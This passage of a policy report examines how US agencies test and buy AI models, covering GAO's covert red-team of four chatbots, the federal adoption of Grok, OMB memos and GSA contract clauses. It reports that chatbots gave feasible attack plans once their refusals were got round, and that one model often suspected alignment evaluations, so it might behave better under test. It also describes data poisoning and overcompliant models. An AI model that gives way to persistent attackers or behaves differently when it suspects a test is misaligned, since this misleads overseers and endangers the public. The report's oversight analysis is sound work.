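### When the tested model differs from the one in use

A few words of instruction can substantially change a model's behaviour without retraining. In July 2025 Grok gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers. FedScoop reports that this followed an instruction, apparently added to its system prompt, to "not shy away" from certain claims.

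Whitman's three kinds of prompt are a sensible response but a small sample of the instructions a model may receive. GSA tests models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A model supplied this way would probably not have had the instruction that caused the trouble in xAI's own chatbot. Agencies that connect their software directly to a model on USAi can also write their own system prompts, which GSA's testers will not have seen.

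CAISI has the reverse problem when a developer gives it a version with fewer safeguards. Testing that version helps show what the model can do, but not how often the finished product would refuse requests.

GSA approves models by family, which saves work but may let in a new model based on tests of related models. Agencies that buy directly received GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise without even a new security certification.

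Bracken reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's technical design for AI, argues that rapid progress can make lengthy trials pointless. He has a point, since a six-month trial may end after the supplier has already replaced the model. But this is a reason to use short tests that agencies can repeat. Running an existing benchmark on another model is fairly easy, as Scale's trial of about 30 models suggests.

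GSA also plans to use records from live systems to detect changes in a model's behaviour. Each agency on USAi gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA cannot see the records of other agencies' users. This protects confidential work, but if one agency notices that a new version of a model has become less reliable, the others won't know unless somebody tells them.

Agencies don't do a good job of sharing what they learn from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which reviewed 13 purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and at GSA, recommended that agencies collect and apply these lessons. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that agencies are less able to strengthen their testing without a system for doing this.

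A model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Testers can no longer assume that a model takes their scenarios for real work. The figure is for only one unreleased model, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may behave the same way regardless. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean trials set a bound only on its failure rate in tests, and more trials of the same kind will not set one for real work.

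Testers could look only at trials in which the model showed no suspicion. If it showed suspicion in 96% of 3,000 trials, 120 would remain. If all 120 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.5%, or 25,000 failures in a million prompts. This method also assumes that the model always reveals its suspicion in a form that testers can read.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those questions than on similar new ones. Scale therefore kept DualChem's data private. NIST took a similar approach with the evaluation platform it announced in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Private questions prevent memorization, but a model can still recognize an unfamiliar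 question as a test.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 GAO tested four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling their developers. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning an attack. They used a scenario involving explosives with two of the chatbots and one involving the electrical grid with the other two. GAO released its report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, that November.

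All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The information in them was not new, but compiling it might otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through its own research and with outside experts. It did not publish the prompts or identify which chatbot produced which plan.

Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company classified a third of the responses as harmless answers and a third as refusals, and said that others steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

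These two accounts are compatible. A company that counts responses can find that its safeguards usually work, but an attacker only needs them to fail at the right moments. An average refusal rate therefore poorly predicts how well a model will resist someone who keeps trying.

GAO tested each chatbot with one scenario, so its test can't rank the four products or show how often an attempt would succeed on any one of them. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Those statements are consistent with GAO's result, but they don't show that the same techniques would now fail.

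Small tests are much better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. If the four attempts were a random sample of similar attempts on similar products, four successes would imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 47%. They were not a random sample, so the figure is only illustrative. Showing with the same confidence that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time would require about 300 attempts, all of them failures and each taking hours of work.

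The findings matter for federal buyers because GSA had already agreed on OneGov prices for all four products. USAi had also offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2025, so versions of their models had passed its red-teaming. GSA's testers may not have looked for this kind of failure, or may have found it and accepted the risk. The models could also have changed by the following spring. GSA hasn't published enough about its tests for outsiders to know which explanation is right.

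GAO tested the commercial products, and an agency's version may have different safeguards. Federal employees also log in under their own names, which should discourage misuse. But a safeguard that fails when a user persists is an alignment failure as well as a public safety problem, because the developers meant the model to refuse. FedRAMP cleared ChatGPT Enterprise around the time of GAO's tests, but a security review would not have caught this weakness, since GAO's investigators did not have to break into any system.

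GSA agreed to the current ChatGPT deal before GAO released its findings. The contract determines whether the government can insist on retesting a product during such a deal.

### Why sandboxes are still useful

A sandbox tester doesn't have to wait for a supplier's documents, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers did with GCC High. GSA can put its own questions to a model, keep the answers and repeat the test at any time. GAO needed even less help because it used the products without the developers' knowledge. The supplier still chooses which version to provide, but it doesn't choose the questions or pay the person who grades the answers.

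Sandboxes also let staff try models on their normal work. A benefits office can see whether an assistant handles the office's confusing case files, which no general benchmark contains. If the work is real, a model that suspects it is being tested is mistaken, and the results don't depend on how convincing a made-up scenario is. But ordinary work rarely creates situations that would reveal a serious alignment failure. An office could wait months before an agent came across a password it had been told not to use, so testers still need to stage some situations.

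USAi is probably most valuable for comparing suppliers. An agency can choose the better of two models without knowing either one's exact failure rate, and many flaws in a set of questions affect both models alike. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, it would have to give each model about 2,300 independent prompts. A few staff members trying two chatbots for an afternoon would run too few prompts for that, and would mostly learn which one they preferred. Even a large comparison could favour the wrong product if one model recognizes tests more readily and behaves better when it does.

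USAi already has much of what an agency would need for a stricter trial, and its console can export results for outside auditors, according to Whitman. An agency could write down its maximum failure rate in advance, keep its questions private and rerun them whenever the supplier changed the model, but USAi leaves that choice to the agency.

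## Agency risk memos and the federal purchase of Grok

After a sandbox trial, an agency official must decide whether to use the model. OMB's rules specify what that official must document, at least for the riskiest uses. Federal staff sometimes write warnings that no rule requires. Officials at several agencies reportedly warned about xAI's Grok, but the government adopted it anyway.

### Which uses count as high-impact

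M-25-21, which OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed in April 2025, attaches its safeguards to uses of AI, not to models. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- someone's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programs
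- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, because the AI's output can still be the principal basis for that decision.

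This approach suits software that does one job, but staff can use a chat assistant for almost anything. Suppose an agency buys one for drafting letters, and a caseworker pastes in a claimant's file and asks whether the payments should stop. If the caseworker relies on the answer, the use becomes high-impact, but no one has registered it. The agency would have to notice the change before it could apply the safeguards.

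### What an agency must do for a high-impact use

The agency must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the system for harm and changes, train the staff who operate it, and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to send feedback.

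Agencies can rarely look inside a commercial model, so the rules let them test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. They may also give test data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency that tested Grok the second way would depend on xAI for its evidence.

The impact assessment has seven parts:

1. The purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, with metrics or a qualitative analysis.
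2. The quality of the data and whether the model is capable of the task.
3. The possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it.
4. A schedule for reassessment.
5. Costs and expected savings.
6. The comments of an independent reviewer.
7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

No part is specifically about whether the model deceives its users or gives in to pressure. But a reviewer could raise these problems, because the memorandum's list of risk factors includes misleading outputs, deliberate manipulation of the AI, and outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions."

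The reviewer must work at the agency and must not have been "involved in the development." That rule is sensible for software an agency builds itself, but when an agency buys a model, nobody there helped develop it. On a literal reading, even the person who pushed for the purchase could therefore be the reviewer. The reviewer's comments must go to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can sign anyway.

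The reassessment rule is stricter than FedRAMP's treatment of new models. It applies after a "significant modification," meaning an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A new version of Grok could easily qualify, but the agency would probably have to test it to find out.

### Waivers, pilots and what the public sees

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first conclude, from a written risk assessment, either that applying the practice would leave people's safety or rights less well protected on balance, or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

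An agency can invoke the impediment ground more easily once it depends on a product. An office that has moved its case files into an AI system can argue that stopping to test the system would interrupt payments. FedRAMP's reviewers similarly worried about disrupting agencies that already used GCC High.

A waiver excuses an agency from a required practice, such as testing. An agency that runs the tests and gets poor results doesn't need a waiver. It has to stop using the AI if it can't properly reduce the risk, but it makes that judgment itself. The rules therefore require more public disclosure from an agency that skips a test than from one that runs the test and accepts a bad result.

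Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people who interact with the AI opt out.

Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, or state that they have none. Most also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report every high-impact use in it individually. They don't have to publish the impact assessments, so an outsider can learn that an agency uses a model to screen benefit claims but may not see what the independent reviewer thought of it.

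The Defense Department doesn't have to inventory its individual uses of AI. M-25-21 also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified systems. For those systems, it refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's own strategy for responsible AI. Pentagon staff could therefore put Grok on a classified network without completing any of OMB's paperwork.

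Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. After that, they had to discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply. GSA signed its deal for Grok about halfway through that one-year period.

### What changed from the Biden administration's rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting people's rights and AI affecting their safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo merged these into one high-impact category but kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention. M-25-21 also kept the waiver process. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* places more emphasis on the change, arguing that the single category simplifies agencies' assessments and narrows the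 focus to systems with demonstrable, significant consequences.

The chief AI officer's job changed more clearly. MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet described these officials as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy."

### Why an informal warning binds nobody

M-25-21 does not require warning memos. Any employee can write one, and it can cover a whole model instead of one use. Nobody has to answer it or publish it, and an official who goes ahead with the purchase doesn't have to explain why.

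A warning has some force if it appears in an impact assessment as the independent reviewer's comments, because the official who accepts the risk must then receive it. But agencies write these assessments for particular high-impact uses, and there may be no such use yet when GSA agrees on a price for a model, since the agreement only lets other agencies order it. A GSA employee who thought Grok was unsafe for the government in general would have had no obvious formal document for recording that view before the deal.

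### From the first meetings to a dropped deal

The government was using Grok before GSA had a deal for it. In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) cited three unnamed people in reporting that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, was using the chatbot to analyse government data. It reported that this potentially violated conflict-of-interest laws, since Musk owned the supplier, and put sensitive information on millions of Americans at risk.

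GSA staff met representatives of xAI on 4 June, though Musk did not attend, according to a source quoted in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. An xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government, carried the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25." A public code repository also referred to GSA's work with Grok. GSA removed it from view in July after FedScoop asked about it.

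That month, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that on 14 July, days after the messages, the company announced its Pentagon contract and a place on GSA's purchasing schedule. A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the group of companies receiving these contracts.

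GSA was more cautious than the Pentagon. In August it made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic and launched USAi without Grok. Carahsoft's website stopped listing xAI's products for federal agencies. WIRED reported that xAI had been due to get a similar deal, and two unnamed sources told the magazine they believed GSA had dropped it because of Grok's hateful messages.

GSA did not confirm this. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was treating all companies equally, and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination."

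### The White House email and GSA's tests

Later in August, WIRED published emails in which GSA's leaders told staff to add xAI's products to the list of approved suppliers, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. Landymore, on the news site Futurism, quotes one from GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH."

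The email is good evidence of what Gruenbaum told his staff, but that line alone doesn't show who in the White House gave the instruction or whether that person knew GSA was still testing the model.

GSA had been evaluating Grok since at least early August, so the White House did not start the review. GSA's AI safety team worked with data scientists from the chief data officer's office to test Grok 3 and Grok 4. They tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause, a GSA official told FedScoop. The chief data officer's office received the results and decided that Grok 4 was usable within the safety team's guidelines.

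Whitman was both GSA's chief AI officer and its chief data officer, so the official responsible for promoting AI at the agency also ran the office that made the decision. The September account did not mention the safety board that Whitman had said would judge the results.

FedScoop did not report the scores, the contents of the guidelines, or whether the testers could reproduce the July messages. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4 passed comfortably or whether the guidelines restricted it to a few harmless tasks. Before GSA announced a result, its purchasing chief had told staff that Grok had to go back on the schedule.

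### A government-wide price, but no place on USAi

GSA announced its agreement with xAI on 25 September 2025. The price of 42 cents lasts for 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov deal at the time. xAI promised a dedicated group of engineers to help agencies adopt its models. GSA (2025) also listed introductory training and help with secure integration.

Grok was still missing from USAi that day, a week after FedScoop reported that the technology was under review. GSA may have had a technical or commercial reason for leaving it out, but this meant that an agency could order Grok for less than a dollar without first being able to compare it with its competitors on the government's own platform.

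More than 30 advocacy groups had urged OMB to bar Grok from government, arguing that it conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI. They wrote again after the deal, according to FedScoop's *The fight over Grok in government rages on*. Several Democratic members of Congress also complained to GSA, but the agreement stayed in force.

### The Pentagon moves towards classified use

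The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, agreed in December 2025 to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, according to the department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would "go live later this month," as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

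On 23 February 2026, Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Grok in classified systems. Four days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had warned about the chatbot's safety and reliability. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the Journal's findings at length in a March letter to Hegseth. The table lists the warnings.

| Who gave the warning | What they examined | What they reportedly found |
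|---|---|---|
| GSA officials | Grok's behaviour; the details of any tests are not public | It was overly compliant, easy to manipulate and possibly out of line with government ethics standards |
| Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI | Grok's safety, in internal memos; no known account of his own tests | It had safety problems |
| The National Security Agency | Grok's security, in a classified review reportedly dating from November 2024 | It raised particular security concerns that other models did not |
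| Unnamed people who had reviewed Grok for government use | Results of "recent testing" | It was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning |

All four accounts come from the Journal's reporting, and the public can't check them against the original documents. Even Warren had to ask the Pentagon in her letter for a summary of what GSA and the NSA had found. The Journal attributes the claim about data poisoning to unnamed people.

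### What the warnings were about

The description of GSA's warning comes from *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The group campaigns against federal use of Grok, so it had no reason to soften the findings.

If the summary is accurate, GSA staff were judging the model's alignment. An overly compliant model goes along with requests it should refuse. If a contracting officer asked an assistant to justify giving a contract to a friend's company, a well-aligned assistant would decline or point out the conflict of interest, while an overly compliant one would write a persuasive justification. An easily manipulated model might refuse at first, then give in when the officer claims a supervisor has approved the request.

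The staff warning seems hard to reconcile with GSA's decision in September 2025 that Grok 4 was usable. Both judgements could be right if the safety team's guidelines allowed only limited uses, or if the staff who wrote the warning had tested different behaviour. The chief data officer's office may also have been more willing to accept the risk than the testers were. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

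Johnson's memos are the least informative about Grok itself, because none of their specific findings are public. His departure is more informative about the Pentagon. According to the Journal's account in Warren's letter, he left partly because he thought "safety and governance had become an afterthought" in the department's push to expand AI. M-25-21 leaves national security systems to the Pentagon's own policies on responsible AI, so Johnson had held one of the jobs meant to provide the oversight that M-25-21 does not.

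The NSA has the most technical expertise of the agencies involved, and it compared Grok with other models. But a review from November 2024 would predate both Grok 3 and Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The problems may have carried over to the new models, or xAI may have fixed them. "Security concerns" could refer to xAI's handling of data or to the model's behaviour. The review was a good reason for the Pentagon to test the current model again, but it was not enough to show that Grok 4 was unsafe.

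Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model relies on. An adversary might, for example, fill the web with pages that give a false specification for an aircraft part, in the hope that a model trained on them will repeat it to a mechanic. If Grok is more susceptible than its competitors, that matters for the supply-chain work the Pentagon wants it to do. The published description omits the size of the difference and how the testers measured it.

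Warren also cited incidents from Grok's consumer service. Hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok had turned up on Google, and researchers estimated that the chatbot had produced more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. These serious failures are evidence of how carefully xAI releases its products, but they are weaker evidence about the government version, which can have different settings and features.

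### What the government and xAI replied

GSA's public defence of Grok came before the Journal reported that the agency's own staff considered the model too compliant. In August 2025, a GSA spokesperson said that every evaluation followed "rigorous safety protocols that prioritize data security and accuracy." In September, an official said that GSA was continuously monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

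Pentagon officials have mostly talked about speed and a choice of suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, quoted one as saying the department was "moving at wartime speed" and wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier. Having several suppliers doesn't make any of the models safer.

When GSA announced its deal, Musk said xAI had the "most capable AI models in the world." In its statements about its government business, xAI apologized for the July messages but otherwise discussed the power of its models and its willingness to help agencies, not the faults that officials later described.

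A defender of the purchase could point out that every chatbot on the market has such faults. FedScoop reported that all four chatbots in GAO's covert test failed it, so an agency can't use that test as a reason to reject only Grok. This defense is harder to apply to the NSA's finding and the claim about data poisoning, because both reportedly rest on comparisons in which Grok did worse than other models.

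### Where Grok stood by December 2026

Civilian agencies were using Grok before it had its own FedRAMP authorization. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management all used it to varying degrees. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories was piloting it to create documents and do general research.

An agency doesn't have to wait for FedRAMP if it signs its own authorization or uses another provider's approved cloud. In August 2025, FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* reported that GSA was also considering sharing its authorizations of AI systems with other agencies so they could start sooner.

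The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring FedRAMP's High review of Grok, which could last until about 2028, well after the 42-cent offer expires in March 2027. Agencies that accept the offer will probably have to decide before the review ends whether to pay full price.

Staff shortages at the sponsor could make oversight harder whichever model it uses. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was talking about AI in general, but M-25-21 requires human oversight of every high-impact use, and a department without the staff to provide it would have to get a waiver or give up the use.

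The Pentagon put Grok on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. The Department of War accredited the service for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Like a FedRAMP certification, an Impact Level concerns the security of the service that runs the model. GenAI.mil already had 1.7 million users, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Pentagon suggested fairly ordinary uses for Grok, such as supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff.

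Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the Pentagon kept it out because of a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted more restrictions on military use. The Pentagon admitted Grok even though its own chief of responsible AI had questioned the model's safety.

Much less is known about Grok's classified use. Warren requested a copy of the agreement and asked what safeguards there were against leaks and data poisoning, and whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys. She also asked whether the Pentagon planned to use Grok in critical operations and, if so, how it would prevent targeting mistakes. She requested answers by 30 March 2026.

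Grok may also have reached the general public through a government website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) reported this in September, but its only listed source is a post on X that Musk shared. The post described Grok as "helping" to power the site, which could mean that the site relies mainly on other models.

### Delay, limited use or nothing

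Grok's public behaviour probably caused the clearest delay. GSA reached a deal with xAI several weeks after its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and WIRED's sources blamed Grok's antisemitic messages. The messages were public on X, so GSA did not need an internal memo to know about them.

The Journal published its story about the internal warnings during Grok's seven-month delay on GenAI.mil, but ChatGPT was delayed too. The Pentagon had said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join the platform, and it arrived on the same day as Grok. A shared cause, such as security accreditation or the technical work of adding new models, explains both delays better than warnings about Grok alone.

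Some evidence suggests that agencies made limited use of Grok. GSA left it off USAi in 2025, and the Energy Department's laboratory started with a pilot. Neither is known to have acted because of a warning, and many agencies start using any chatbot by drafting documents with it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that ChatGPT and Claude were far more prominent among the government technologists she spoke to. Grok's reputation may have discouraged some agencies, but they may also have preferred the other products.

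The warnings don't seem to have changed the Pentagon's decision to buy Grok. The department agreed to classified use after the NSA's review, and it gave Grok to its wider workforce six months after the Journal made the warnings public. There is no public sign that it set a condition in response to any of them, though it may have done so privately, since the agreement on classified use isn't public.

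The warnings gave Congress something specific to ask about, but only because somebody told a newspaper about them. An employee's warning is more likely to reach the responsible official without a leak if the employee is the independent reviewer of a particular high-impact use, because the official must receive the reviewer's comments before accepting the risk. At the Pentagon, this option is not available for a model on a classified network.

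## Contract clauses on how a purchased model must behave

Since 2025 the White House, OMB and GSA have turned a presidential order against "woke AI" into contract terms that bind suppliers on how their language models must behave. The terms deal mainly with truthfulness and political neutrality, and some come closer to an alignment requirement than anything in FedRAMP's rules.

### Two principles from the White House

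President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that developers have built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when the reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting.
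- Ideological neutrality. A model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The first principle overlaps with alignment. A model violates this principle if it sounds certain when it is guessing, and a buyer can test for that by asking questions with known answers. The ban on partisan judgments is harder to test because it depends on the developer's intention. If two models gave identical slanted answers, one because its developer wanted them and the other because of an accident in the training data, only the first developer would have broken the ban.

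The order makes the ban easier to satisfy by telling OMB to let vendors comply through disclosure, such as by showing an agency the model's system prompt. It also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay for decommissioning if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time.

### What OMB told agencies to ask for

OMB already had a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025). It covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring and protection against vendor lock-in, according to Digital Government Hub's summary, *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased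 AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), to implement the executive order.

Under M-26-04, an agency buying a language model must request four things from the vendor:

1. The acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product.
2. A model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores.
3. Tutorials or other resources for users.
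4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it. The optional items include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, scores on honesty tests, and results from the vendor's own bias tests. A bias test might use pairs of political prompts, such as asking a model to defend a tax cut and then a tax rise, and compare how thorough the two answers are.

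OMB set no passing score for any of this. A vendor could meet the request for a card by submitting one that shows its model slanted 30% of its answers to political questions.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that OMB never specified how detailed the cards must be, so a vendor can submit generic answers. xAI published no card when it first released Grok 4. In a later card, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about them. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias."

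Her criticism of the documents is well founded, but she goes too far in claiming that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. Her argument doesn't need that claim, because a tester can score a model's answers without knowing how it produced them. She also notes that M-26-04 doesn't mention the independent evaluation that M-25-22 requires. OMB says the newer memorandum, M-26-04, complements the older one, so the requirement should still apply, but an agency that followed only M-26-04 could easily miss it.

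She also objects that complaints about bad outputs go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to create their own process for staff to report violations, but neither that process nor the vendor's has to be public.

Existing contracts are a bigger gap, because agencies must add the new terms to them only "to the extent practicable," or at the latest before using an option to extend. GSA agreed on a price for Grok in September 2025, two months after the executive order and before OMB's guidance, so the deal didn't have to include the terms. Hickok calls this "a massive loophole" and doubts that the government will enforce its principles against Grok. A White House official had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh," but by March 2026 Hickok could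 find no sign of them. Under the memorandum's wording, though, an agency that placed a new order for Grok after 11 December 2025 should have included the terms.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. Unless OMB extends it, the memorandum expires in December 2027, a year before the current ChatGPT deal ends.

### GSA's two drafts and what companies objected to

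GSA published its first draft clause on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026), shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use." The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would similarly have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose." It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies," but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model. The supplier would presumably have had to remove an added filter that caused refusals, but could have left in place refusals that the developer had trained into the model.

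The same draft required suppliers to report changes that weakened "safety guardrails," but it also reserved GSA's right to make a supplier remove some of its safeguards.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. It also replaced a ban on foreign AI with an instruction to "maximize" the use of American models. A supplier would owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a problem that GSA had described to it in writing. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased introduction and clearer scope.

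More than 75 comments arrived by August, many of them about who should answer for a model's behaviour. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how those models behave. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide one. Nvidia objected that developers who publish models for anyone to download may never see government data or know that an agency is using their models, so they couldn't meet the clause's obligations. Microsoft was also concerned about open and third-party models.

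The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that companies reselling or adapting models generally can't "guarantee model neutrality" because they didn't train the models and can't make the developers change them. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when the developer refuses to cooperate.

All of these companies would benefit from lighter duties, but they are right that a contractor can't fix a model it doesn't control. If GSA had accepted every objection, however, nobody would have been responsible for a downloaded model, because the developer never handled the data and the platform never trained the model. A platform can still test a model before offering it, switch it off or choose a better one, so GSA had good reason to keep the contractor responsible for those decisions.

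### The final wording

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 in memo RGO-2026-01. It used a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause at once, that it took effect on 19 October, and that officers may decide whether to add it to existing contracts. The table compares the versions on the most disputed points.

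| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Supplier must make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Supplier must ensure that the model is "developed and monitored" in accordance with them | List of principles removed; supplier must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological judgments | No "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion"; no intentional partisan judgments | No "ideological dogmas"; diversity, equity and inclusion no longer named | Ban on partisan judgments removed; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
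| Suspension | Until the supplier has "satisfactorily addressed" performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
| Lawful government use | Licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | Licence only for the purposes and scope of the contract | Will reports no return to the broad licence |

The change to "reasonable efforts" alters the contractor's obligation. GSA's March text required the AI system to be truthful, whereas the final text requires the contractor to try to "design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate answers. A contractor whose model often gets facts wrong could therefore comply if it had made a serious attempt to prevent the errors.

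GSA's sentence on uncertainty is also ambiguous. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete. GSA surely means that the model should acknowledge uncertainty, but grammatically the duty falls on the contractor. It is also unclear whether this duty is absolute or requires only reasonable efforts, as a supplier would argue in a dispute.

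The government can run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government." The last phrase could cover a test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions. The March draft provided for tests of the product "as deployed and configured for government users," which would avoid approving one version and using another. It also let GSA keep its test questions secret.

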